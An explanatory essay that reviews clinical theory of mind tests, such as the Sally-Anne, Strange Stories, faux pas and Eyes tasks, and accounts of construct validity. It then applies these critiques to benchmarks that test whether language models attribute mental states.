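# What critiques of clinical theory of mind tests imply for evaluating machine social cognition

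## The tests, where they came from, and what construct validity means

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. For example, someone who sees a colleague pat her pockets outside a locked office uses it to predict that she will go back to her car for her keys. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested this ability with short tasks, most of them devised for young children or autistic people. Artificial intelligence researchers now give the same tasks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developmental and autism researchers have long disagreed about what the tasks measure. Their disagreement matters for machines too, because treating a model's score as a sign of social understanding assumes that the task measures social understanding.

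### A chimpanzee and two dolls

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. In a later restatement, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), Premack added explanation to prediction. The 1978 paper asked only whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states at all, and left aside whether its theory is accurate or complete.

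Their subject, a fourteen-year-old called Sarah, watched four thirty-second videos of an actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung too high, or lay outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. After each video, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed the actor solving the problem. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not give away the answer. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on trials with the cement blocks.

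Premack and Woodruff considered other explanations for that score. Matching objects in the photograph to objects in the video would not have singled out the right answer, because every object appeared in every video. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without considering what the actor wanted. She had spent years reaching for things herself, and they conceded that the experiment could not rule out this explanation. She might also have picked what she would do in the actor's place, which would show that she understood his purpose but not that she understood what he knew. The worry about an alternative route, a way to reach the right answer without the ability being tested, therefore dates back to the paper that introduced the term "theory of mind".

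Another weakness of the videos was that the actor never believed anything Sarah knew to be wrong, so she never had to distinguish his view of the cage from her own. A false-belief task requires that distinction because it asks what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised one for young children in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used Wimmer and Perner's puppet-play method to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. The result was the Sally-Anne task, which Uta Frith recalls designing with Alan Leslie and with Simon Baron-Cohen, then her PhD student, who ran the experiment.

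In one trial, the experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the belief question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The child passes by pointing to the basket and fails by pointing to the box, where the marble is.

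Two control questions follow, because the belief answer is ambiguous by itself. The reality question asks where the marble really is, which identifies a child who pointed to the basket only because she missed Anne's move. The memory question asks where the marble was in the beginning, which identifies a child who pointed to the box because he had forgotten the basket. These questions don't rule out every other explanation. A child who guesses between the two containers has an even chance of passing the belief question, and a child with a habit of naming the first hiding place passes it every time. One remedy is a true-belief control, a matched version in which Sally stays and watches the move, so her belief is correct and the right answer is the box.

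### Tasks for other ages and other people

The unexpected-contents task, or Smarties task, also suits preschoolers. An adult shows the child a closed tube that normally holds sweets and asks what is in it, then opens it to reveal pencils. The adult then closes the tube and asks what another child who has not looked inside will think is in it.

Second-order false-belief tasks involve beliefs about beliefs and suit children a few years older. Suppose Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally now knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. The tester asks where Anne expects Sally to look.

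Some autistic people pass at both levels, so researchers developed several later tests to find difficulties that the simpler tasks miss. In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994), test-takers explain why a character said something that is not literally true. For example, a girl who hoped for a different present might tell her parents that she loves the one they gave her. A good answer is that she wants to spare their feelings. The mental state named has to fit the story. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, found that autistic adults could give mental-state answers but had trouble giving ones that fitted the context. They performed normally on a control task that didn't involve mental states.

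Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999) set out the faux pas test in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* for school-age children, including those with what clinicians then called Asperger syndrome. It has ten stories with a social blunder and ten without. In one story, Kim helps to bake an apple pie for her uncle and carries it out to him, and he tells her he loves pies, except for apple. In the matching control story, the guest simply likes the pie. After each story the tester asks whether anyone said something they should not have, and what it was. The tester then asks a comprehension question, such as what kind of pie it was, and whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. The child scores a point only by answering all the questions about a story correctly. Stone and Baron-Cohen adapted the format for adults in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)*,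 and researchers have used it in studies of the frontal lobes and of dementia.

The hinting task comes from schizophrenia research. The participant hears a short exchange in which one character hints at something, such as by telling someone sitting by the window how hot the room is, and has to say what the speaker really means. If the participant doesn't understand the hint, the tester adds a plainer one and gives partial credit for understanding that.

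Autism researchers devised the animated triangles task, which has no story to follow. Two triangles move around a screen, sometimes aimlessly and sometimes as if one were coaxing or tricking the other. Viewers describe what they saw, and scorers rate how much each description refers to intentions and thoughts and whether it fits the scene.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the Eyes Test) is for adults of normal intelligence. *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, the 1997 paper that introduced the first version, says that second-order tasks only test up to a mental age of about six, so an adult who passes them may still have an impaired theory of mind. In the revised test, described in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2001), people see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each, they choose which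 of four words, such as serious, ashamed, alarmed and bewildered, describes what the person is thinking or feeling. There is no independent record of what the people in the photographs felt. The correct word is the one that two of the researchers proposed and at least half of a sample of 225 adults then chose, with no more than a quarter choosing any single alternative.

### From the playroom to the benchmark

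In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. To make one from a task for children, researchers write the scene as a paragraph, add a written question, and often supply several answers, one of which counts as correct. They can then make more items by changing names, objects and places. The score is the share of correct answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, describe static text scenes scored for accuracy as the usual pattern. To interpret the score, researchers compare it with the scores of children of a certain age or of adults.

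Most of the tests listed above were already stories, so they are easy to convert to text. The triangles task and the Eyes Test need images. Benchmarks also focus disproportionately on beliefs, as tests for young children did. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 220 measures for young children, about three quarters of which dealt with beliefs. In a text version, the reader has only the wording to go on, including any mistakes. In one control story from the published faux pas test for children, two boys called Sam and Eddy stand at the sinks, but a boy called Peter, who has not appeared in the story, speaks the last line. That error would need to be fixed before the story is used in a benchmark.

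The main machine studies, as Wang and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, describe them, include these:

- Le and colleagues (2019) generated more than a thousand stories on the Sally-Anne model, with memory and reality questions as well as belief questions.
- Kosinski (2023) wrote forty false-belief tasks.
- Ullman (2023) made small changes to such tasks to see whether models still coped.
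- Shapira and colleagues (2023) produced new stories on the pattern of the faux pas test.
- Van Duijn and colleagues compared several models with children aged seven to ten.
- Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults, on the Strange Stories among other tasks.
- Chen and colleagues (2024) built ToMBench, a benchmark in English and Chinese that covers eight kinds of task.
- Riemer and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts a partner's behaviour also adapts to it.

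Kosinski used language models' scores on his forty tasks to suggest that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Psychologists had been asking for seventy years whether people's test scores can support this kind of inference, which is a question of construct validity.

### What a score is a measure of

A construct is an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from test scores and other evidence. Theory of mind is a construct, as are anxiety and mathematical ability. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

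In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) briefly use the example of a mathematics test. If observing students at work shows that many of their errors come from misreading the questions, a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics, because the student may be good at mathematics but weak at reading. Reading is an auxiliary demand here, meaning something the task requires besides the ability the tester wants to measure. A high score is less affected, since a student needs both skills to get one. The same asymmetry between passing and failing recurs throughout the debate over theory of mind tests, though a high score can also mislead if there is a way to reach the right answers without the ability being tested.

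### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists agree that a test should measure what its users say it measures, but they have never settled what would make that true. In Cronbach and Meehl's classic answer, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a "nomological network." These laws can relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to each other. At least some of them must involve something observable, or the construct is not scientifically admissible. To validate a test, a researcher uses the network to work out what the test should and should not correlate with, then tests those correlations.

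Cronbach and Meehl's main illustration is an imaginary test, X, that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) Using X to predict sweating is uncontroversial, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because X could just as well measure academic ambition. They then imagine more findings. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients in an anxiety state have the highest average score of four diagnosed groups. These findings are what one would expect from a theory of anxiety, and X has almost no relation to social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

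Validity on this account comes in degrees, and correlations can sometimes put bounds on it, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at .60 with laboratory problems that require creativity, then .60² = 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity explains. The true share lies between 36 and 84 percent, a wide range that Cronbach and Meehl expected further studies to narrow.

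On this account, people who hold different theories of a construct can't validate a test for each other, which matters for theory of mind. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second that a test is valid and the first that it is not. Many researchers have never spelled out a network at all. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few follow the 1955 recommendations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

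Samuel Messick in 1989, and Michael Kane after him, moved the question from the test to what people conclude from its scores and do with them. A validation is then an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own support. Take a child who points to Sally's basket:

1. The tester counts the answer as correct, which assumes that the scoring rule is sound.
2. The tester infers that the child would do as well on other false-belief tasks.
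3. From there the inference runs to life outside the test, where the child presumably keeps track of what other children know.
4. A clinic decides on that basis that the child needs no further assessment.

The argument can succeed at the second step and fail at the third. A score may also be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so the question "is this test valid?" is incomplete unless it specifies the purpose. Critics find the account too broad because it includes the ethics and consequences of testing in the idea of measurement. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that it offers little help in defining the construct.

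*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the answer. In the marble task, they would study what has to happen in a child's head between seeing Anne move the marble and pointing to the basket, and whether a theory of mind plays a part in it. The definition is clear but hard to satisfy, because researchers must show that theory of mind exists and has effects of its own, whereas the network account requires only a construct with a well-supported place in a theory.

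Suppose vocabulary alone decides which children pass a false-belief task, and that children with large vocabularies are also more popular and better at lying. The scores would then match much of what a theory about theory of mind predicts. Borsboom and colleagues would still call the task an invalid measure of theory of mind, because theory of mind plays no part in producing the scores. Someone following Cronbach and Meehl might accept the task as valid until a study that included vocabulary revealed the problem. On Kane's approach, a nursery could defend using the task to predict which children will settle in easily, but a clinician could not defend using it to diagnose a missing theory of mind.

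These positions overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest. Kane himself relies on networks when the construct is theoretical, and if a causal process of the kind Borsboom requires exists, it should produce correlations. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models, chiefly because it does not require showing that a model has the attribute as a real inner cause.

### The kinds of evidence

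Whichever account they favour, researchers mostly argue from the same few kinds of evidence. One is reliability, which is how consistent a score is across items, occasions or scorers. High reliability is little evidence of what a test measures, but low reliability limits how strongly its scores can correlate with those of other tests. If two tests measure exactly the same attribute, with reliabilities of .50 and .60, their scores should correlate at only about √(.50 × .60), or .55. A low correlation between two theory of mind tests can therefore come from noise alone, and often there is no reliability data to check this. In the review of 220 children's measures that Wang and colleagues cite, only 20.2 percent came with any information on reliability or validity. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that high agreement among items can lower validity. Forty variations on Sally-Anne will probably agree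 with one another better than a mixed set of tasks would, while covering much less of the construct.

Convergent validity is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same construct. If the Strange Stories and the faux pas test both measure theory of mind, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If they don't, the result alone doesn't show whether the problem is in one of the tests, in both, or in the assumption that there is a single ability for them to measure.

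Predictive validity is how well test scores predict behaviour that the construct should affect outside the test. (Cronbach and Meehl use the term more narrowly, for outcomes measured some time after the test.) Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, examine whether scores predict everyday social skills, empathy, and relations with peers. This evidence matters most to someone who cares about conduct rather than test performance.

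Known-groups validity is evidence that a test separates groups already believed to differ on the construct. In the classic example, researchers checked a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have seriously undermined the scale. A perfect split would also have been suspicious, since some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who don't attend are devout. The Eyes Test is supported partly by this kind of evidence. In the 2001 study, fifteen men with diagnoses of Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism averaged 21.9 out of 36, against 26.2 for 122 adults from the general population, and the groups' scores overlapped a good deal. Such a comparison is only as sound as the prior belief about the groups, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject the belief that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

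## What it would mean for a model to have a theory of mind

Researchers who ask whether a language model has a theory of mind do not all mean the same thing by the question. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, blame much of the disagreement about machines on this. They separate three claims that someone might be making:

1. The model gives the answers that people give to questions about mental states.
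2. The model reaches those answers by the computations that people use.
3. Those computations are theory-like, meaning that they rely on a general account of how mental states cause actions.

Each claim includes those before it. Someone can accept that a model gives humanlike answers without accepting any claim about how it gets them.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues use multiplication to explain the difference. We could test whether a model has learned to multiply by checking that it gives the same products as people. A lookup table, which stores the product for each pair of numbers, would pass if the tester used only stored pairs, but it would not count as having learned the multiplication algorithm, however many answers it got right. They add that people sometimes use lookup tables too (most adults remember that seven times eight is 56), so memorising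 a few answers doesn't rule out having learned to multiply.

In theory of mind, the input is an observed action and the output is a belief, desire or intention. Suppose a person maps an action *A* to a mental state *M* by a function *f*, and a model maps *A* to *M′* by a function *f′*. Researchers can test whether *M* = *M′* or whether *f* = *f′*. Matching outputs on a set of test items can't prove that the functions match, because many functions agree on any finite list of inputs.

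The more specific, theory-like claim is that people have a general model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and use it to infer mental states from actions. When Sally walks to the basket, they work out which beliefs and desires would have sent her there. Psychologists have not settled whether people do this. People might instead imagine themselves in Sally's place, or read mental states fairly directly from what they see. If either alternative is right, an AI model could perform the same computations as people without having anything like a theory.

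*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) draws a related distinction between "causal" theory of mind, which is understanding mental states as causes of behaviour, and "associative" theory of mind, which is predicting behaviour from cues to mental states. Either is enough to guess where Sally will look. Getting her to look in the box is harder, because it requires some idea of which belief to change and what that change would lead to.

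Hu and colleagues argue that researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models have a theory of mind largely because they test different claims. In the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. Street and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-4 did better than adults on inferences nested six levels deep. Both studies compared GPT-4's answers with people's. Ullman, and later Shapira and colleagues, made small changes to test items and found that models failed the changed versions after passing the originals. They inferred that the models had not been solving the originals the way people do. Both sides can be right, since GPT-4 could match people on the standard items while using a different method.

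This explains a good deal, but not everything. If people get an altered item right and a model gets it wrong, the model has failed to match their answers too. So the two camps also disagree about which items to count. A wider range of items also makes answers better evidence about computations, since fewer shortcuts will fit all of them. (Models that reason before answering cope better with such changes, the finding that gives *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) its title.)

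Hu and colleagues want evaluations to focus on computations. They argue that nobody can write a test item for every use of theory of mind, just as nobody can list every multiplication problem. They point to AGENT, a benchmark that changes the scene between training and testing but keeps the principle the same. For example, a machine might train on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on a scene with a barrier that has a hole in it.

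### When a task requires representing another mind

Researchers who study people had already raised a similar problem with their own tests. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic measures in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all. They proposed two criteria for identifying tasks that do require representing another person's mental state.

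To meet the "non-merging" criterion, a test must require the test-taker to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two people who both believe that a television remote is on the sofa. If one of them says that the other thinks it is on the sofa, nobody can tell whose belief the answer is based on.

A test meets the "mentalizing" criterion if simpler processes are not enough to explain a right answer. In Kim and colleagues' example, someone who sees laughter and reports joy may only be recognising a visual pattern, without thinking about what is going on in the other person's mind.

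The Sally-Anne task meets the non-merging criterion because the child knows that the marble is in the box and Sally does not. Its true-belief control fails the criterion by design, since Sally and the child agree about where the marble is, so a right answer is informative only when compared with the answer in the false-belief version. Quesque and Rossetti also judge that false-belief tasks meet the mentalizing criterion. That seems right only if the tester includes the true-belief control, which detects a habit of naming the first hiding place.

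In their analysis, Strange Stories also meet both criteria. The reader knows that the girl with the disappointing present doesn't love it and has to work out that she wants her parents to believe she does.

The Eyes Test fails as a test of theory of mind because its photographs come with no story, so the test-taker has no conflicting view to keep apart from their own. Quesque and Rossetti attribute success on the test to recognising and categorising expressions, and they give much the same explanation for the animated triangles task.

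Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, tested this classification on 207 American undergraduates. If the classification is right, scores on the Strange Stories should correlate with scores on a false-belief task with several levels of nesting, and the two perceptual tests should correlate less with either. The Strange Stories and the false-belief task correlated at .27, the strongest correlation between any two of the five measures, and at .26 after adjustment for vocabulary, executive function (skills such as holding back a response) and social background.

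The Eyes Test correlated at no more than .11 with any other test. The triangles task had higher correlations, .18 with the Strange Stories and .19 with the false-belief task, and a factor analysis grouped these three together. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that the three tasks all involve explaining a character's actions within a story. The evidence on the Eyes Test is weak because the ten-item version they used had a reliability of only .31.

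Both criteria need interpretation before they apply to a language model. A child watching the dolls has her own view of the room, but a model has only the text, and Kim and colleagues treat the full text as the model's perspective. In one of their conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. Asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, the model should answer that she doesn't know. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) warns that many evaluations lose the distinction between self and other because the model reads the entire conversation. This isn't a problem in Kailey's case, because the right answer depends on what she missed. But when a character knows everything in the text, the model can answer correctly by reporting the facts, without separating the character's perspective from its own.

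For the mentalizing criterion, the simpler process to rule out is pattern matching. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may answer correctly because the question resembles examples in its training data. Kim and colleagues guard against one such shortcut by writing wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, but no single control can exclude every shortcut. Because the criterion only excludes explanations, a task could also meet it fully and still leave open whether the model's computations resemble a person's.

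Even a task that meets both criteria leaves out part of what people do. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into deciding whether, and how deeply, to think about someone's mental states, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that benchmarks test only the inference, because the wording of the question reveals what the decision should be. In ordinary conversation, people have to make that decision without being told. To check their claim about benchmarks, the researchers asked models how many levels of belief each question in two benchmarks required. GPT-3.5-turbo struggled, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect.

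### An ability or a theory

François Quesque later organised an attempt to standardise the vocabulary. It took six years and involved 45 researchers, including Simon Baron-Cohen and Uta Frith from the original Sally-Anne study. The resulting paper, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly et al., 2024), identifies two current meanings of "theory of mind". Some researchers use the term for the ability to attribute mental states, and others use it for the hypothesis that people do so using a set of concepts and principles about minds.

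The panel recommends calling the ability "mentalizing", a broader use of the word than in the 2020 criterion, and 90 percent of its members agreed with the definition. It would reserve "theory of mind" for using everyday psychological knowledge to think about minds, such as the principle that mental states differ from person to person, and 80 percent agreed with that. Using a theory of mind would then be one of several ways of mentalizing. The panel would also replace terms such as "mindreading" and "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing".

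None of the definitions won unanimous support. Two of the 45 participants declined to be listed as authors, and accepting authorship did not mean endorsing every definition. Quesque and colleagues also concede that their panel may be biased and that long habit may keep researchers from adopting the proposal. Papers on language models mostly still use "theory of mind" in the older, broad sense.

Quesque explained the change in The Transmitter's interview *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*. He said that a person either has a theory or doesn't, whereas tests produce a range of scores. He would rather hear that autistic people are less efficient at mentalizing than that they have "no theory of mind".

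The same distinction is useful for machines. A score of 75 percent on false-belief tasks supports a claim about how well a model attributes beliefs, provided the tasks are sound. It is weak evidence that the model has a theory, because that is a claim about what the model relies on to produce its answers.

### A test for a theory

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) test directly for a theory of mind, which they take to be a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They look for three properties. This causal model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, working equally well in situations that differ only on the surface. And it should be consistent, so that the same model is used to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

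Their first study used a small imaginary world called ContainerWorld. A character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes one or both fruits. The possible contents, beliefs and desires combine to give 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 cases. For each case, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

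Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the predictions of a rule-based model of human reasoning and of simpler versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. The full model predicts that Jason will choose the box in 85 percent of cases, because the basket is worth the walk only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o agreed more with the full model than with any simpler version, including one that always predicts the box. They took this as evidence that GPT-4o may be coherent.

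The second study moved the same problem to a film festival, called MovieWorld. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. Every case in MovieWorld has an exact counterpart in ContainerWorld, so a model with an abstract theory should give nearly the same pattern of answers in both. GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the two worlds correlated at only .48. When GPT-4o had to infer missing mental states from an action, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between the worlds, at .78, but its inferences about desires hardly did, at .18. When it had to infer both together, the correlation was .39.

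The third study tested GPT-4o's consistency within each world. Suppose Jason likes only oranges and believes the basket has oranges. A model predicts a 90 percent chance that he walks to the basket if he thinks the box holds only apples, and a 10 percent chance if he thinks it holds only oranges or both fruits. If the three beliefs about the box start out equally likely, seeing him walk to the basket should raise the probability of the apples-only belief to .9 / (.9 + .1 + .1), or about 82 percent. Muchovej and colleagues calculated what GPT-4o should have inferred from its own predictions and compared that with what it did infer. They also checked, more leniently, whether the mental state it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just seen. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected on both measures, in both worlds.

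These are better tests of a theory than another set of Sally-Anne stories, but the conclusions go somewhat too far. The researchers call GPT-4o's predictions and inferences "unrelated", but the results show only that they are less than perfectly related. The study also doesn't compare the .48 with human scores. People might not treat an 85-minute wait as equivalent to a 50-step walk, in which case their answers would also differ between the worlds. Hu and colleagues advise measuring human performance for this reason, instead of assuming that people would be near perfect.

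The study also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The researchers expect other language models to do no better because they think such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns, but they allow that later models might develop a theory of mind. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the models of 2026.

Another approach is to look inside the model for representations of mental states. *CoSToM* (2026) uses two copies of the same language model. One reads a dialogue, and the researchers transfer its internal activity at a chosen layer to the other, which has to answer questions about the characters' beliefs, desires and intentions from that activity alone. Correct answers show that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model normally uses it in the way a theory would. Hu and colleagues also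 warn that deciding which internal features are relevant already depends on a definition of theory of mind.

### Whether the computation has to be human

Requiring a model to use human computations is open to an objection from Millière and Rathkopf (2024). In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, they call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from ours. They judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is. For example, a network that has learned a general algorithm for adding can add even if people use a different one, but a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it doesn't help with new sums.

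Hu and colleagues would also reject the table, and they too worry that a system can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Their example is a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, which would pass the mirror test of self-recognition. The disagreement is over whether a computation that is general but unlike ours would count as theory of mind. Even that depends on how closely the computations are compared, since two methods can be the same in outline but differ in detail. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what would make a network's computation "the same" as a person's.

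Psychology already has a precedent for using the term more broadly in *minimal theory of mind*, a proposed form of cognition that tracks what others see, know and believe by representing simpler relations rather than beliefs as such. Within limits, this is enough to pass tasks that many researchers had treated as decisive. If that can count as a limited theory of mind, the fact that a machine reasons differently from adult humans is not by itself a reason to deny it the term.

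The objection does not account for GPT-4o's failure, because Muchovej and colleagues designed their second and third studies so that a non-human theory could pass. They compared the model's answers with one another, not with a human standard. Their approach also separates having a theory of mind from having the human one, which Hu and colleagues' nested claims tie together. A non-human theory would probably be good enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model in unfamiliar social situations. A psychologist who wanted to use the model to learn how people understand each other would still need its computations to match people's.

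## Why a failed test need not show a missing theory of mind

Muchovej and colleagues took GPT-4o's errors as evidence that it lacks a theory of mind. That inference holds only if nothing else about the questions caused the errors. Developmental psychologists have argued over the same inference since the 1980s, because most children fail the Sally-Anne task until around age four. Many researchers concluded that three-year-olds do not yet understand that people have beliefs. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, rejected that conclusion with one argument about what the task requires and another about what theory of mind includes.

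### What else the task requires

Their argument about the task goes roughly like this:

1. Failing a task shows that a child lacks theory of mind only if she has everything else the task requires.
2. A false-belief task also requires memory, attention and language.
3. Three-year-olds fail other tasks that make similar demands but have nothing to do with beliefs.
4. So a three-year-old's failure on a false-belief task does not show that she lacks theory of mind.

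To pass the Sally-Anne task, a child has to follow two characters through a story, remember where the marble was, remember where it is now, and understand that the tester is asking where Sally will look, not where she should look. The control questions check some of this, but small lapses add up. If a child understands false beliefs perfectly but manages each of those four steps 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, she will get through all four only 52 percent of the time (.85⁴).

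Several researchers tried making the task easier by asking the question more plainly, making the marble's move less striking, or reminding the child what Sally believed. Three-year-olds often passed these versions. Even the easier versions are still hard in one way, though, because they involve a false belief. Most beliefs are true, so a child can usually predict where people will look for something from where it is. To pass, the child has to override a rule of thumb that nearly always works.

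Three-year-olds also fail tasks that don't involve beliefs, which suggests that reasoning about beliefs isn't their only difficulty. In the false-photograph task, an adult takes a picture of a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. Failure here could still reflect trouble with representations of every kind, including pictures and beliefs, so Bloom and German add the screens task, which doesn't require reasoning about a representation. An adult puts a marble in a box and hides the box and an empty basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the adult puts another marble in a second box and then moves it to a second basket. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although they only have to say where the marble behind the screen is.

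None of this shows that three-year-olds understand false beliefs. Bloom and German allow that the children might fail because of the tasks' other demands, because they don't understand false beliefs, or for both reasons. They thought the reason for failure was clearer in older autistic children, who in several studies failed false-belief tasks but passed the photograph and screens tasks. That comparison is now less secure, since Gernsbacher and Yergeau list several studies that found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic children on simple false-belief tasks.

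### What theory of mind includes besides false beliefs

Bloom and German's other argument is that theory of mind covers mental states in general, and a false belief is only one kind. If children attribute other mental states before they can reason about false beliefs, they have a theory of mind that a false-belief task doesn't detect. This would be true even if the task required only an understanding of false beliefs.

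There is good evidence that very young children have some understanding of other people's minds. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while their parent was either in the room or away. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to the shelf if the parent had not seen it put there. Children under two also understand pretence, attribute goals to others, and copy what an adult was trying to do even when the adult failed.

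Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, explain how false-belief tests came to dominate the field. In reply to Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee study, several philosophers proposed testing whether a subject can attribute false beliefs to others, because a subject who does so can't simply be reporting the world as she sees it.

Phillips and Norby accept that reasoning but argue that other mental states can give the same assurance. They call seeing and knowing "factive" states, since nobody can see or know something that isn't so. For them, the key requirement is to track another person's understanding of the world separately from one's own. Attributing ignorance can meet this requirement. If I know about a surprise party and realise that you don't, I have to keep your view of the world separate from mine, even though you believe nothing false.

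One example comes from free-ranging rhesus monkeys. An experimenter put a grape in each of two boxes with bells on their lids, but the bells on one box had been silenced. When he put his head between his knees, 12 of the 14 monkeys that tried to steal a grape went to the silent box. When he watched them, 11 of 16 went to the noisy one, a split that could easily arise by chance if they had no preference. The monkeys seem to have avoided the noise only when he would have learned something from it. A simpler rule about averted faces would also have to explain why the monkeys favoured the silent box only when his face was averted.

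A language model that fails false-belief items may still be able to keep track of who knows what. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes both false-belief tasks and a task in which a character pays attention to an unfamiliar object.

### Whether something changes at four

Psychologists who defend the task reply that it still marks a real change in how children think. Alison Gopnik held that at about four, children adopt a new model of the mind in which beliefs represent the world and can be wrong. She thought three-year-olds' success on easier versions showed at best a fragile and fragmentary understanding. Bloom and German concede that the easier versions lower the age of success by only six months to a year, so the change might come a little earlier than researchers had thought. The timing is also fairly regular. *Theory of Mind in ADHD* cites a 2001 meta-analysis (a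 statistical pooling of many studies) by Henry Wellman and colleagues in which children from different cultures, languages and social backgrounds succeeded at similar ages.

Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) provide evidence against a conceptual change at age four in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*. They tested how the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what one knows bias one's judgement of what a less informed person thinks, affected 230 children aged three to six. When the task did not require children to overcome this bias, the younger ones were as likely to pass as the older ones. A defender of conceptual change could answer that the tasks use false beliefs to create a conflict between the child's view and another person's, and that a child with no knowledge of her own to set aside does not face that conflict.

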